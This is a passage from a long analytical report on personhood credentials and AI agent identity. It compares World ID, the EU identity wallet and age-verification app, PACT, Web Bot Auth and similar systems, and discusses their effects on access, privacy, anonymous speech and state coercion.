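The token identifies the person the agent acts for only as reliably as the identity provider does. South and colleagues allow a link to an ordinary email account, which doesn't prove who that person is or that they have only one account. They therefore suggest combining delegation with a personhood credential for sites that want to admit only agents acting for verified humans.

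Existing OAuth systems also have trouble with agents that delegate to other agents. A user's travel agent might ask a hotel agent for a room, and the hotel agent might ask a third agent to take the payment. The user's bank would then need proof that each step traces back to the user's permission. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to consent and that there is only one step of delegation. As of April 2026, the paper found no widely deployed token format that could prove a whole chain. Without one, an agent may reuse its user's token, and the service can't distinguish the agent from the user.

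### Naming the operator

Web Bot Auth identifies the company or platform that runs an agent. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on its website and signs each of the agent's requests with the matching private key. The site receiving a request fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only OpenAI can sign requests as ChatGPT's agent, so the site can detect other programs that claim to be it.

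Each signature covers the name of the site and has an expiry time, so someone who copies it can't use it elsewhere or for long. A stolen key is a bigger problem because the protocol has no way to cancel one. The operator can only remove the key from its own website, and each other site keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its saved copy.

Operators have a good reason to sign. Sites' defences link automation with abuse, so agents are "guilty by association", according to slides for a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

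Cloudflare's *The age of agents* uses the term "signed agents" for agents that end users direct but whose requests are signed by the platform. The signature doesn't identify the user, so if one of a platform's million users abuses a site, the site can either block the whole platform or put up with the abuse. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes such agents as intermediaries that hide users from sites.

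Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare now offers sites a "Hashed User ID", which lets them act against one account behind a shared agent. But a banned user could open another account with the same platform unless the platform limits accounts per person. Platforms could use personhood credentials to enforce that limit.

| | Anonymous personhood link | Authenticated delegation | Web Bot Auth |
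| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the service learns | A real person backs the agent, under a pseudonym | The user's identity as the provider records it, the agent and its permissions | Which operator runs the agent |
| Whom it can hold responsible | The unnamed holder, through suspension | The user, by name if the provider has checked it | The operator |
| What limits agents per person | The service's count for each credential | Nothing, unless the provider limits accounts | Nothing, unless the operator limits accounts |
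| Status in late 2026 | In use through AgentKit | Built on widely used standards, but without a common format for chains of agents | In use by several large operators, as a draft standard |

The IETF's working group adopted Web Bot Auth as a draft on 1 September 2026, after companies had been using it for months. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month. For now, a missing signature is therefore weak evidence that an agent is fake.

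Standards for identifying the user are less advanced. Cloudflare has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take this work to standards bodies, but has not named its members. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists eight organisations working on related problems. Flanagan, who also co-wrote the white paper, found less duplication than one might expect between the two she examined.

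### Human backing and human presence

All three designs depend on the agent declaring itself, but a holder can sign up in person and then quietly let software use her account. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, warns public services and businesses that an agent working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. He recommends limiting important actions, with measures such as spending caps, fresh confirmations and a way to undo mistakes. For example, a bank can ask a customer to confirm a $2,000 transfer whether she or her software started it.

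Porcelli accepts undeclared software by design and calls this "delegation tolerance". A person's software may use her tokens within her allowance, so a token doesn't show that she is reading the site herself. This is reasonable for a news site that mainly wants to keep out crawlers nobody is accountable for. In an April 2026 post, Cloudflare similarly argued that knowing whether a visitor is human doesn't solve most site owners' problems, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans."

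On a dating site, though, people want to talk to a human. Axios reports that Tinder is integrating World ID, but a World ID doesn't show who writes a profile's messages. Adler and colleagues note that some people already let AI use dating apps for them. They suggest that a site could forbid this for verified accounts and look for signs of it, such as activity at all hours, but software can easily be set to run only during waking hours.

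The argument from voluntary disclosure also fails on dating sites, where an undeclared agent looks just like its holder and other users can't tell that a disclosure is missing. On TradeHub, an unverified agent is openly an agent, so buyers can notice that nobody vouches for it. Letting people label their agents would help those who are happy to be open about them, but someone who benefits from seeming to be present has no reason to use the label.

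Face checks can't prove that the credential holder writes his own messages either, because he can pass a check and then copy his next reply from a chatbot. Two people who are dating will eventually find out by meeting, but members of an anonymous forum may never meet. A limit on posts per account at least keeps an undeclared agent from dominating the forum's discussion.

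## Systems in use and under construction

World ID is the only large system in use that comes close to meeting both requirements, the credential limit and unlinkable pseudonymity. The EU's identity wallets will give the limit a firmer official basis, but they can't yet restrict each person to one pseudonym per service. Most other projects check something other than personhood or exist only as specifications.

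| System | Who issues it | What it attests | What a service learns | Scale | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World ID | World, through its Orbs | A person whose irises World had not already enrolled | A valid proof and a nullifier | About 18 million people, by World's count | In use |
| EU identity wallet | Each member state | A resident's official identity record | The signed record, with any details the service requests | All EU residents are eligible | Due by the end of the month |
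| EU age-verification app | A dedicated provider | An age above some threshold | That the holder is old enough | Depends on which states offer it | Specification published, with states urged to offer the app by the end of the month |
| Clear Human Web | One issuer that checks EU wallets | Possession of an identity record | A valid token and the name of its issuer | None | Design on paper |
| PACT | Any site that can vouch for a visitor | An account, subscription or phone number | Whether the visitor is within the site's limit | None | Early drafts |
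| x401 | Any issuer the site accepts | Whatever the site asks for | The credential the wallet presents | Depends on the credential | Draft specification |
| First Person credentials | Companies, universities and communities | Unique membership of a group, and relationships | What the holder chooses to prove | Limited to each group | In development |
| British Columbia's Person Credential | The provincial government | A resident's identity details | The details the holder reveals | One Canadian province | In use |

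### World ID

World reported that it had verified 17,827,388 people by the end of 2025. According to Larkin and DiResta's *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (2026), it also reported nearly 38 million users, so more than half of its users had not proved they were human. In mid-April 2026, Axios gave the company's count of verified people as 17.9 million. If both verification counts were current, World had added fewer than 125,000 people in three and a half months, an increase of less than 1%.

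About 1.1 million of these people were in North America, fewer than one in 300 residents. An American service that required a World ID would therefore turn away nearly everybody.

World has given conflicting figures for how many times people have used their IDs. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that Tiago Sada, chief product officer of World's developer, Tools for Humanity, put the total at 150 million at a launch event in April. A World press release a week later quoted him as saying it was more than 450 million. Those totals work out to eight and 25 uses per verified person, and neither separates uses on other companies' services from the rest.

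The partnerships in the same press release ranged from working software to plans. Tinder had run a pilot in Japan and was extending it to other markets, including the United States. Verified users get a badge and, for a limited time, five free "Boosts", which show their profile to more people nearby. Vercel, which makes tools for building websites, had a working feature that pauses an automated process until a verified human approves the next step. Docusign was "teaming up" with World on electronic signatures, but the release gave no launch date. Okta, which manages company logins, had only a waiting list for a beta version of a planned product. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars had promised to reserve some tickets on its 2027 tour for verified humans. World denied reports of a business relationship with Bruno Mars or Live Nation.

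Zoom has gone furthest since then. It announced its partnership with Tools for Humanity on 17 April (Zoom, 2026) and then opened a beta for businesses. Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* describes the beta. The feature became generally available to business customers on 18 October, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026). A participant who passes World's three-way face match gets a "Human" badge that everyone on the call can see. The badge then stays on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. On the longest setting, the badge shows that someone passed a check on that account in the past month, but it doesn't confirm that the face now on the screen is real.

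A company using Zoom also wants to know more about participants than a forum does. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. A credential showing only that a caller was a unique human would not have been enough, because the employee needed to know that the caller was a particular colleague. World accordingly describes a successful match as confirming that the caller is the person "who is expected". World's product is reasonable, but it uses a personhood credential to check identity, so its success would be little evidence on whether anonymous credentials reduce fake accounts.

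World lists five firms as initial design partners for the Zoom feature, including Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Torpey reports that Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm have also bought World's cryptocurrency. Their interest is therefore weak evidence of demand from companies without a stake in World. The Zoom feature is part of a wider set of tools for financial firms, which Singal (2026) describes in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* as a defence against fraud. World named no bank as a customer when it launched the tools.

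World ID limits people to one credential more strictly than any other system here, because a single issuer checks each new iris against those of everyone it has enrolled anywhere. Holders can add a passport, but this only adds information to their existing credential. Each service sees a different nullifier for the same holder, except where it looks up agents in AgentBook. However, the strict limit depends on World being the only issuer, an arrangement Adler and colleagues argued against.

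### Orders against World

Authorities in several countries have restricted World's scanning. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop in May 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the companies behind World to delete the biometric data they had collected there, because they had obtained people's consent by offering cryptocurrency. The Philippines' National Privacy Commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 for much the same reason. Torpey also lists action by authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia. According to Larkin and DiResta, Colombia has ordered the project's "immediate and permanent closure" there for breaking data protection law.

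World could meet the Kenyan and Philippine objection by no longer paying people to enrol. That would probably slow its growth further, but it would not change how the system works. Hong Kong's objection is harder to meet, because an iris-based duplicate check can't work without photographing irises.

An order to delete data can also weaken the limit of one credential per person. Suppose World deletes a Kenyan woman's iris code but leaves her credential valid. A later search for her iris code won't find a match, so she could enrol at an Orb in another country and get a second credential. World could prevent this by cancelling her first credential as well, but then she would lose it without having done anything wrong.

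All World IDs also depend on one company's finances. Tools for Humanity told staff about layoffs in June 2026, and its cryptocurrency was trading about 95% below its peak in October. A sale of the currency raised $52.5 million in July, so the company is not obviously about to close. But if the company closed, someone else would have to keep the Orbs and the duplicate search running, or nobody new could enrol.

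### Other private issuers

The number of credentials in a system can far exceed the number of people behind them. Humanity Protocol, which scans palms, has reported more than eight million IDs. In leaked audio from June 2025, its founder, Terence Kwok, said that there were nine million IDs, many of them bots, and that the number of verified people was approaching one million. Kwok later confirmed to DL News that just under one million of the IDs were verifiably human.

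Larkin and DiResta also describe two much smaller projects based on vouching. Proof of Humanity has registered just over 20,000 people. Applicants give up their anonymity by publishing a photograph and a video of themselves, and an existing member then vouches for them. BrightID's basic check is a Zoom meeting in which a host confirms that the newcomer is a real person. This check is less reliable now that live faces can be faked, and Zoom offers companies protection against fake faces in its meetings. The largest application that uses BrightID, the funding platform Gitcoin, had 32,447 verified BrightID users in February 2026.

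ID.me, an American identity verification company, reports more than 157 million users, nearly nine times as many people as World has verified. Many people have a reason to sign up because US agencies such as the Social Security Administration accept it. But ID.me stores scans of users' documents and faces centrally and passes details such as name or age to services that request them. It is meant to prove identity and does not try to provide unlinkable pseudonymity.

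### The EU identity wallet

Every EU member state must offer its residents a free identity wallet by the end of December 2026. Because the official record in the wallet must be unique within the state, a limit of one credential per person would have a legal basis that no private issuer can match. The wallet must also be able to create a separate pseudonym for each service.

With this system, a forum can't yet limit each person to one account while keeping its members anonymous. One person can get several pseudonyms at the same service, so allowing one account per pseudonym would not limit accounts per person. The forum could count people by their official records instead, but then its members would no longer be anonymous.

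The wallet doesn't fully provide unlinkability either. Even a service that requests no details from the official record receives a signed document that it could recognise later. Porcelli reports that the Commission's reference software includes Frigo and shelat's zero-knowledge proof as an option, but that the option is documented only for use in person and is switched off in the reference app. Someone who uses such a wallet on a website would therefore present an ordinary signed document.

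From 24 December, a service must also register before it can request information from a wallet. It then identifies itself to the wallet with a certificate, which helps protect holders from sites posing as other sites. Registering is a small burden for a bank, but a volunteer who runs a forum for 300 gardeners would have to do it just to check whether a newcomer is a person.

### The EU age-verification app

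Sites that need to know only a visitor's age can use the EU's age-verification app without registering. A dedicated provider checks the holder's age and gives her app a batch of attestations, each for use at one site. The site checks the attestation against a public list of trusted providers. The app can also make a zero-knowledge proof, which is the specification's preferred method and which the holder can reuse until it expires. In April 2026, the Commission urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year.

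An age attestation doesn't limit how many accounts a person can open. An adult with 30 single-use attestations could open 30 accounts on the same forum, and each would appear to belong to a different adult. The provider also sees every attestation it issues, so it could identify the holder if a site sent one back. Even so, the app is the EU's nearest official precedent for a personhood credential, because it lets unregistered sites rely on a proof derived from an identity check by someone else.

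### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli, an independent researcher, wants to do the same for personhood. In a paper last revised on 31 October 2026, he proposes a "Clear Human Web" of sites that would admit only visitors a person vouches for. Only the issuer would register. It would check people's wallets and supply the blind tokens described earlier.

A site joins by putting a small program called a "gate" in front of its pages to ask for tokens and check them. Search engines and other declared crawlers can enter by signing their requests with Web Bot Auth, if the site allows them.

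The person who publishes the site needs a proof too. The issuer signs the site's domain name without seeing it, using a blind signature, and the gate shows the signature to browsers as a badge. The badge shows that some person vouched for the site in the current period. It doesn't show that a person wrote the pages or that the site is honest, so someone running a fraudulent shop could get a badge as easily as anyone else.

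The design would also give publishers a better estimate of how many people read their sites, though still a rough one at first. Each token opens one session, so the issuer has to give people enough tokens for ordinary reading. If everyone got 60 tokens a month, 600 sessions on a site could come from as few as ten people or as many as 600. The number could even be below ten, because current wallets don't stop one person from collecting several allowances.

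The Clear Human Web is strong on unlinkability but doesn't yet meet the credential limit, and its tokens don't give a site a pseudonym for recognising a returning visitor. Porcelli proposes three changes to the wallet to fix this. The first would limit each person to one pseudonym at the issuer. The second would let the wallet prove that it holds an official record without revealing anything in it, and the third would let it create a pseudonym for each site within that proof. A site could then allow one account per person without a token issuer.

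Whether sites could avoid registration is also a matter of interpretation. Porcelli reads the regulation as applying only to parties that rely on wallets directly, and cites the age-verification app in support. His reading seems plausible, but it isn't a ruling. He also leaves open who should keep the public list of trusted issuers. This matters because an issuer that signed tokens without checking wallets could let any number of bots into every site that accepts its tokens, until someone removed it from the list.

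### PACT

Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) on 22 June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. It did not name Apple, whose devices already use a related kind of token, as a partner.

According to Cloudflare's press release, sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" will issue tokens that prove "a human is in the loop". Mozilla's technical description (2026) makes the more modest claim that a site needs only to limit how much each visitor can do, because bots do harm mainly by acting on a scale no human could match. To stop an attacker from posing as many visitors, the limit has to depend on something hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription, an account in good standing or a verified phone number.

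Suppose a woman who pays for a VPN, a service that hides her network address, visits a forum for the first time.

1. Her VPN company has already given her browser some endorsement tokens. PACT calls a company in this role an Anchor.
2. The browser exchanges one endorsement for a credential from the forum's Moderator, the party that manages its limits. The Moderator might be the forum itself. It learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has endorsed her, but not which one.
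3. The credential contains a hidden counter, which might start at 100. Each time she loads a page, the browser proves that the counter is above zero, and the Moderator lowers it by one without seeing the number. If she behaves well, the Moderator can raise it.
4. If she posts spam, the Moderator can refuse to return an updated credential, and she loses her access.

The Moderator can't link her visits to one another, yet it can still cut her off. Ordinary blind tokens don't allow this.

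But these steps don't show that she is a person, or that she has only one credential. If she also has a verified phone number and an old email account, she might get endorsements from three Anchors and exchange them for three credentials at the same forum. The Moderator will refuse an endorsement it has already accepted, but it can't tell that three different ones belong to the same person. Some Anchors may check very little. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the draft specification behind PACT, allows an Anchor to endorse someone for solving a CAPTCHA. It also suggests that autonomous crawlers could hold credentials, with no human involved.

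The cost of cheating depends on the weakest Anchor that a Moderator trusts. A phone verification costs an average of $0.26 in the US, so an operator could spend $2,600 to qualify for 10,000 endorsements if every verification worked. Because the Moderator can't see who endorsed a newcomer, it has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, and Mozilla expects it to set this low enough for the weakest Anchor.

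That protects a site fairly well against a crawler trying to fetch a million pages, since each credential starts with little access and the Moderator can cut it off. It is much less effective against sockpuppets on a forum. If 10,000 fake accounts each posted only twice a day, they would all stay within a limit meant for ordinary people, and no single account would look abusive.

PACT could still help deliver personhood credentials. Their issuers could act as Anchors, and a forum could choose to trust only Anchors of this kind. Porcelli notes that the MoLE drafts already include a proof that the visitor holds a valid digital document, such as a driving licence, from an accepted issuer. However, the nullifier in that proof depends on the document and the period but not on the site. If the holder used the proof at two sites in the same period, the sites could match their records. She would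 have to accept this or use the proof at only one site per period.

The work is at an early stage. *MoLE Protocols* (2026) defines two ways to prove an endorsement and three kinds of credential. Like the architecture draft, it dates from 6 July and is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted. The IETF has created a mailing list for MoLE, but it doesn't belong to a working group. Mozilla says that many details remain to be worked out and the whole system needs rigorous privacy and security analysis. Schlesinger and colleagues want visits to stay unlinkable even if an attacker has a powerful quantum computer, a goal that looks more urgent since the cryptographic findings of December 2026.

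Older systems based on the same kind of token are already in daily use. Apple uses them in Private Relay, which hides users' network addresses, and the search engine Kagi uses them for private searches. In those systems, a few parties agreed in advance who would issue and accept tokens. PACT would let any site become an Anchor, which would make it harder for a Moderator to know which Anchors to trust. Mozilla suggests combining encrypted reports from many visitors to find out which Anchors endorse the most abusers, without revealing which Anchor endorsed any particular visitor.

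### x401, First Person credentials and British Columbia

x401 is a draft method for requesting credentials on the web. Its editors work at the companies Proof and Circle, and version 0.2.0 names proof of personhood among its uses. A site says which credential it wants, and the visitor's wallet presents it. Whether this meets either requirement depends on the credential. If the wallet presents an ordinary signed document, two sites can recognise the same visitor, and in the EU, Porcelli points out, every site that asked a wallet this way would have to register.

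The First Person credentials under development in Linux Foundation groups would show only that a member is unique within a particular company, university or community, so a person could hold one credential per group. A student who also has a job and contributes to an open-source project could hold three, and a forum that accepted credentials from all three groups would have to allow that student three accounts. That may be acceptable for a project that mainly needs to confirm that a new contributor is a real person.

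British Columbia's Person Credential is closer to the digital driving licences discussed earlier. The provincial government issues it to residents, who keep it in a wallet app and can reveal some identity details without the rest. It offers good evidence that a real resident is behind an account. But a forum that sees only a few details can't tell whether that resident already has another account there, so it would still need a nullifier or some other way to count each resident's accounts.

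### What has come of the 2024 recommendations

Adler and colleagues hoped that people would be able to choose among several issuers, each with its own limit. That has hardly happened. World runs the only large register of unique people, an EU resident will usually depend on one state, and PACT's many Anchors don't check for uniqueness. Okta's planned product comes closer, because it would let people verify themselves by several methods, including World ID.

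Identity checks have also changed little since the white paper questioned the use of selfies without other evidence. ID.me and the British company Yoti still compare a selfie with a government document. World, whose main selling point is that it checks people in person, added selfie tools in April.

The advice to collect little data has had more influence on designs than on the most widely used services. The issuer in the Clear Human Web would record only a pseudonym and how many batches of tokens it had supplied, while ID.me keeps people's documents and face scans. Linking AI agents to people has progressed further in practice, through AgentKit and Vercel's approval step. Some services also keep credentials optional, as Adler and colleagues suggested a site could. Tinder does not require the badge, and under PACT a visitor with no endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account.

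World was already scanning irises for World ID and the EU wallet regulation was already law when the white paper was published, so the paper contributed little to either system. It also left open whether credentials would make people more confident online. Tinder's pilot in Japan could have tested this, but World announced the expansion to other countries without saying whether the pilot had reduced the number of fake profiles.

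## Effects on access, speech and power

A Tinder user without the verification badge loses little, because she can still use the app. She would lose much more if public agencies, employers or the main political forums came to expect a credential. No large service appears to require every user to have a personhood credential yet, so most evidence about the effects comes from age checks, national identity schemes and interviews.

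### Who would go without

The white paper put the number of people without an official identity document at about 850 million. The World Bank's 2025 estimate is more than 800 million, or one person in ten, according to eTrade for all. An issuer that relied on passports or identity cards could not enrol these people.

Fewer than 800 million internet users would lose access, because many of the 800 million people without legal identity are children whose births were never registered, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. But a paper document may not be enough for an issuer that works online. *Global Progress in Identification*, from the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), reports that about 2.9 billion people have no digital identity for remote transactions. Women, rural people and the less educated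 are more likely to lack one.

A refugee with a passport may still lose access, because renewing the passport might require visiting an embassy of the government she fled. If her new country gives her papers, she can enrol again, but with a new secret she could not be linked to her existing forum accounts. Adler and colleagues want credentials to survive changes of citizenship and residence, and note that the fear of losing access can itself weigh on people.

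Other requirements also exclude people. SpruceID, a digital identity company that employed one of the white paper's authors, acknowledges that millions of Americans have no smartphone. Getting vouched for is hard for people with few contacts. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation*, quote a BrightID user who complained, "It's hard for me to connect with people to create the social graph." One interviewee said construction work had blurred his father's fingerprints, and another said travelling to an Orb was impractical.

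Having several kinds of issuer would help someone who lacks only one of the things an issuer might require. It would do less for a homeless man who has lost his papers, owns no phone and knows few people who could vouch for him.

Adler and colleagues reply that credentials might also open services to people who currently have no digital identity. They add that if nobody can tell people from AI, services may start to distrust all strangers, which could also hurt some groups more than others. Both points are plausible, but the first depends on issuers finding ways to enrol people whom existing identity systems miss.

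### When optional proof becomes necessary

Adler and colleagues think exclusion is less likely if services ask for credentials only for extra features. That works when the extra is a badge or a few free boosts, but less well if a platform like Veritalk counts only shares by verified accounts in its list of popular posts. An unverified member could still post and share, but the rule that keeps sockpuppets from influencing the list would also exclude her shares.

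Some of the white paper's recommendations would add to the pressure to enrol. It calls for governments to promote credentials in public comment processes, where people without one have the most to lose politically. It also suggests using credentials to screen requests for aid, though it acknowledges that extra paperwork already keeps many eligible people from claiming aid.

Larkin and DiResta report that people often join national identity schemes because they feel they must. They were summarising Tech Policy Press' *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust*, a survey of seven countries, which describes personhood credentials as something people would use "voluntarily". DiResta also co-wrote the white paper.

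Courts and legislatures can limit this pressure. India's Supreme Court ruled that banks may not require details from Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, to open an account. Adler and colleagues ask whether government-issued personhood credentials should face similar restrictions. But many recent laws increase the pressure. In *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID*, Arroyo (2026) describes laws in Britain, Europe, Australia and the United States that keep children from opening social media accounts or require a parent's permission. To apply such a rule, a platform may have to check adults' ages too.

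Most websites that check visitors' ages seem to do so only where the law pushes them to. In August 2025, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (*Papers, Please*, 2026) visited the home pages of the million most popular websites through connections in three US states: Georgia and Texas, which required adult sites to check ages, and New York, which did not. Among the roughly 780,000 sites that loaded from all three states, they found an age-verification provider on 1,650 when visiting from Georgia and on 619 when visiting from New York. Nearly two thirds of the 1,650 showed no provider to a visitor from New York.

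*Papers, Please*, the Georgia Tech team's summary, interprets the New York sites as evidence that the laws are spilling over into a state without one. The detailed results support this only weakly. ID.me was the most common provider in New York, and Minocha and colleagues suspect the sites were using it to check identity rather than age. Fewer than 100 of the 619 sites labelled themselves as adult.

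Many adult sites don't check visitors' ages even where the law requires it. In Georgia and Texas, researchers detected an age-verification provider on only about 14% of the sites that labelled themselves as adult. The true share is higher, because the researchers looked only at home pages and their software missed some providers.

### Fear of being traced

A credential could discourage people from speaking even if nobody can trace them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people who need anonymity must also believe they have it. They cite the US Supreme Court, which has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that mandatory age checks turn even privacy-preserving proofs into "speech chilling mechanisms".

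There is good evidence that people avoid identity checks, and that promises about their data do little to change this. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invited 1,635 adults to watch clips from R-rated romantic films and told them that a company called AgeGuardian first had to verify their age. The researchers had invented AgeGuardian to see who would go through with the check, and they randomly assigned each person one version of it.

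| Check | Share who completed it |
| --- | --- |
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate based on an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from the face by AI | 51% |
| Government ID | 23% |
| Government ID, with a promise to use the data only for the age check | 24% |
| Government ID, with a further promise to delete it afterwards | 27% |
| Government ID and a test for a live person | 18% |

The promises made no statistically significant difference. But participants had little to lose by leaving and no reason to know AgeGuardian. More people would probably show an ID to open a bank account. A personhood credential would also require an ID only at enrolment, and the experiment didn't test how people react to later requests for an anonymous proof.

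A zero-knowledge proof protects privacy much better than a promise to delete data, but most users can't check either one. One of Ide and Sharma's interviewees had heard that World protects privacy with advanced technology, but said, "I don't exactly know how much privacy I have". Adler and colleagues list as an open question how someone without training in cryptography could confirm that an issuer keeps its commitments.

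Critics and vendors disagree about how well zero-knowledge proofs protect privacy. In EFF's *ZKP’s Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (2026), Daly Barnett argues that an issuer could track every use of an age credential. Iain Corby, who heads a trade association for age-verification companies, replies that a well-designed system keeps the issuer from learning where anyone uses a proof, and that a badly built system doesn't mean the proofs are defective.

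Corby is right about the mathematics, since the issuer takes no part when a holder presents a zero-knowledge proof. But Barnett's concern about real systems is reasonable. EFF reports that the EU's age-verification app enabled its zero-knowledge features only in a demonstration version. Ordinary users would struggle to tell the two versions apart. Corby recommends independent audits against international standards, which would help, although users would have to trust the auditors.

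Other people may also discount what an unverified person says. Suppose a nurse posts anonymously about unsafe conditions at her hospital and doesn't use a credential because she fears her employer could trace it. The hospital could suggest that a bot wrote the post. Adler and colleagues foresee this problem, but they also say a credential could lead people to believe a genuine account they would otherwise have dismissed. They add that if verified users keep behaving badly, people may feel pressure to reveal more about themselves to earn trust. No study seems to have measured these effects for personhood credentials.

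### Coercion when each person has one identity

Even someone whom nobody can trace may be pressured into revealing her identity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a 2025 essay that zero-knowledge proofs don't remove this danger. According to Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks*, he attributes the remaining risks to "attempting to uphold a one-identity-per-person property".

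Suppose the police stop a woman who uses a political forum anonymously. Today she could show them one harmless account and keep quiet about another. On a forum that allows one account per person, they would know she can't have a second. If they also got the secret in her credential, they could find her accounts at every service whose records they had, whereas accounts opened with separate email addresses don't share a secret that exposes them all.

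A security chip can keep the police from copying the secret in a person's credential, but they could still make her unlock her phone and log in to each service. Letting her have three unlinkable accounts per service would not solve the problem, because the same secret generates the nullifiers for all three.

Buterin prefers "pluralistic" identity, in which no single issuer dominates. With credentials from two issuers, the woman could show the police one and hide the other. But a bot operator could use a second credential to open another account. A stricter limit on accounts per person makes the police more certain that they have found all of someone's accounts, so a service can't fully protect dissidents this way without also letting bot operators open some extra accounts.

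The risk that police could exploit personhood credentials is still hypothetical, and few people hold such a credential yet. Police in some places can already force people to unlock their phones, so the credentials would add danger mainly for people who stay safe by having accounts that nobody knows about.

### Withholding and cancelling credentials

A government could also silence critics by denying them credentials. Adler and colleagues note that it could ban an issuer's hardware, seize control of it or refuse credentials to particular groups. EFF warns that authoritarian governments could press an issuer to cut off a user. Georgia Tech raises a similar concern about proofs based on digital driving licences. The standard for these licences must allow cancellation but doesn't specify how, so a badly designed system might let officials block someone's internet access by cancelling her licence.

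How quickly a government could take away a dissident's credential depends on the design. An issuer with no record of which key belongs to whom can't cancel her credential, but it can still refuse to renew it. Monthly expiry makes renting credentials more expensive, but it would leave her a few weeks at most, whereas yearly expiry might leave her months. If her proof depends on a driving licence, the state knows which document to cancel.

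A foreign issuer could give her another credential, but that helps only if the services she uses accept it.

### Who decides which credentials count

Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, researchers at the web browser company Brave, warn in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that credentials based on central authorities "create new control points". EFF's *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025) argues that because people can't create their own official ID, their relationship with the government that issues it "will always be imbalanced".

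An issuer may decide which services can use its credentials. In India, private companies have to apply to the government before they can identify people by their Aadhaar number. Services also decide which issuers to accept. If a service accepted only World ID, credentials from other issuers would be useless there. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that issuers and services may make these choices in their own interest. They also note that some issuers have a cryptocurrency, which complicates their relationship with credential holders.

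Adler and colleagues recommend audits and democratic oversight, and suggest a right to have an issuer delete your data if you no longer trust it. These measures could restrain an issuer that misuses data, but most would not make a service accept another issuer's credentials. A law or contract would have to require that.

A credential also doesn't stop a service from asking for more information. EFF points out that zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent sites from demanding data they don't need. Adler and colleagues warn that a dishonest site could tell a holder that her credential needs rechecking and ask her to upload a photo of her ID.

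Power may also concentrate because large issuers are more useful. Ide and Sharma describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which services have little to accept until issuers exist, and issuers have little reason to start until services accept their credentials. The first issuer to become popular could therefore be hard to displace. Similar rules, such as those requiring age verification, can also favour large services. EFF's (2026) guide calls age gates a "windfall for Big Tech" and a "death sentence" for smaller platforms.

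### What happened with age verification

The American market for age checks shows how concentrated this kind of business can become. Minocha and colleagues looked for more than 60 providers. Yoti, a British company, was on 60% of the Georgia sites where they found any provider (991 of 1,650) and 62% of those in Texas.

Most of those sites, however, seem to belong to two customers. The researchers link 701 of the 991 Georgia sites to Hammy Media, which runs adult sites, and another 214 to Multi Media, LLC. That leaves 76 sites, so the 60% mostly reflects two companies' choice of supplier. The concentration still affects visitors. Of the thousand most visited sites, 37 had a provider in Georgia, and more than 80% of those were adult sites that Hammy Media probably runs.

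If two large platforms chose the same issuer of personhood credentials, millions of people would have to deal with that issuer, even if dozens of competitors existed.

Yoti's service also shows what a provider can learn. It collects face photographs, IDs, the names of the sites people want to visit, technical details that could identify their devices and, for some checks, credit card details. It passes some information to other companies, which locate network addresses, process cards or check documents. When people proved their age by credit card, the payment company Stripe could see which site they were trying to reach. Yoti said it had since fixed this, but the researchers it told have not confirmed it.

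When the US Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025, by six votes to three, the majority wrote that sites and their providers "have every incentive to assure users of their privacy". The findings about Yoti suggest that this incentive isn't enough to protect users. A personhood issuer would have much the same incentive, so its users would need a design that keeps the issuer from learning which sites they visit.

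Governments can undermine such a design by requiring sites or providers to keep records. Most of the 25 state laws that Minocha and colleagues examined require them to delete identifying data after the check. Virginia's does not, and Tennessee's requires at least seven years of "anonymized" records. Tennessee also requires sites to recheck users after 60 minutes. A similar rule for personhood credentials would make people present proofs far more often than is needed to limit accounts.

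### What 23 people wanted from a credential

Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 adults online in October 2024. They recruited participants through social media posts and two paid-research platforms, CloudResearch and Prolific, and gave each a $30 gift card for a 90-minute session. The study was open to people living in the United States, the European Union or Britain. The text accounts for only 22 participants, ten from the US and 12 from the EU and Britain. The table of participants lists the other as living in New Zealand.

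The study's participants were young, and all had used services that required them to verify themselves. About two thirds had a graduate degree, the same share had a background in technology, and nearly half had studied or worked in computer science. The study therefore reveals little about how people who can't easily get a credential think about one.

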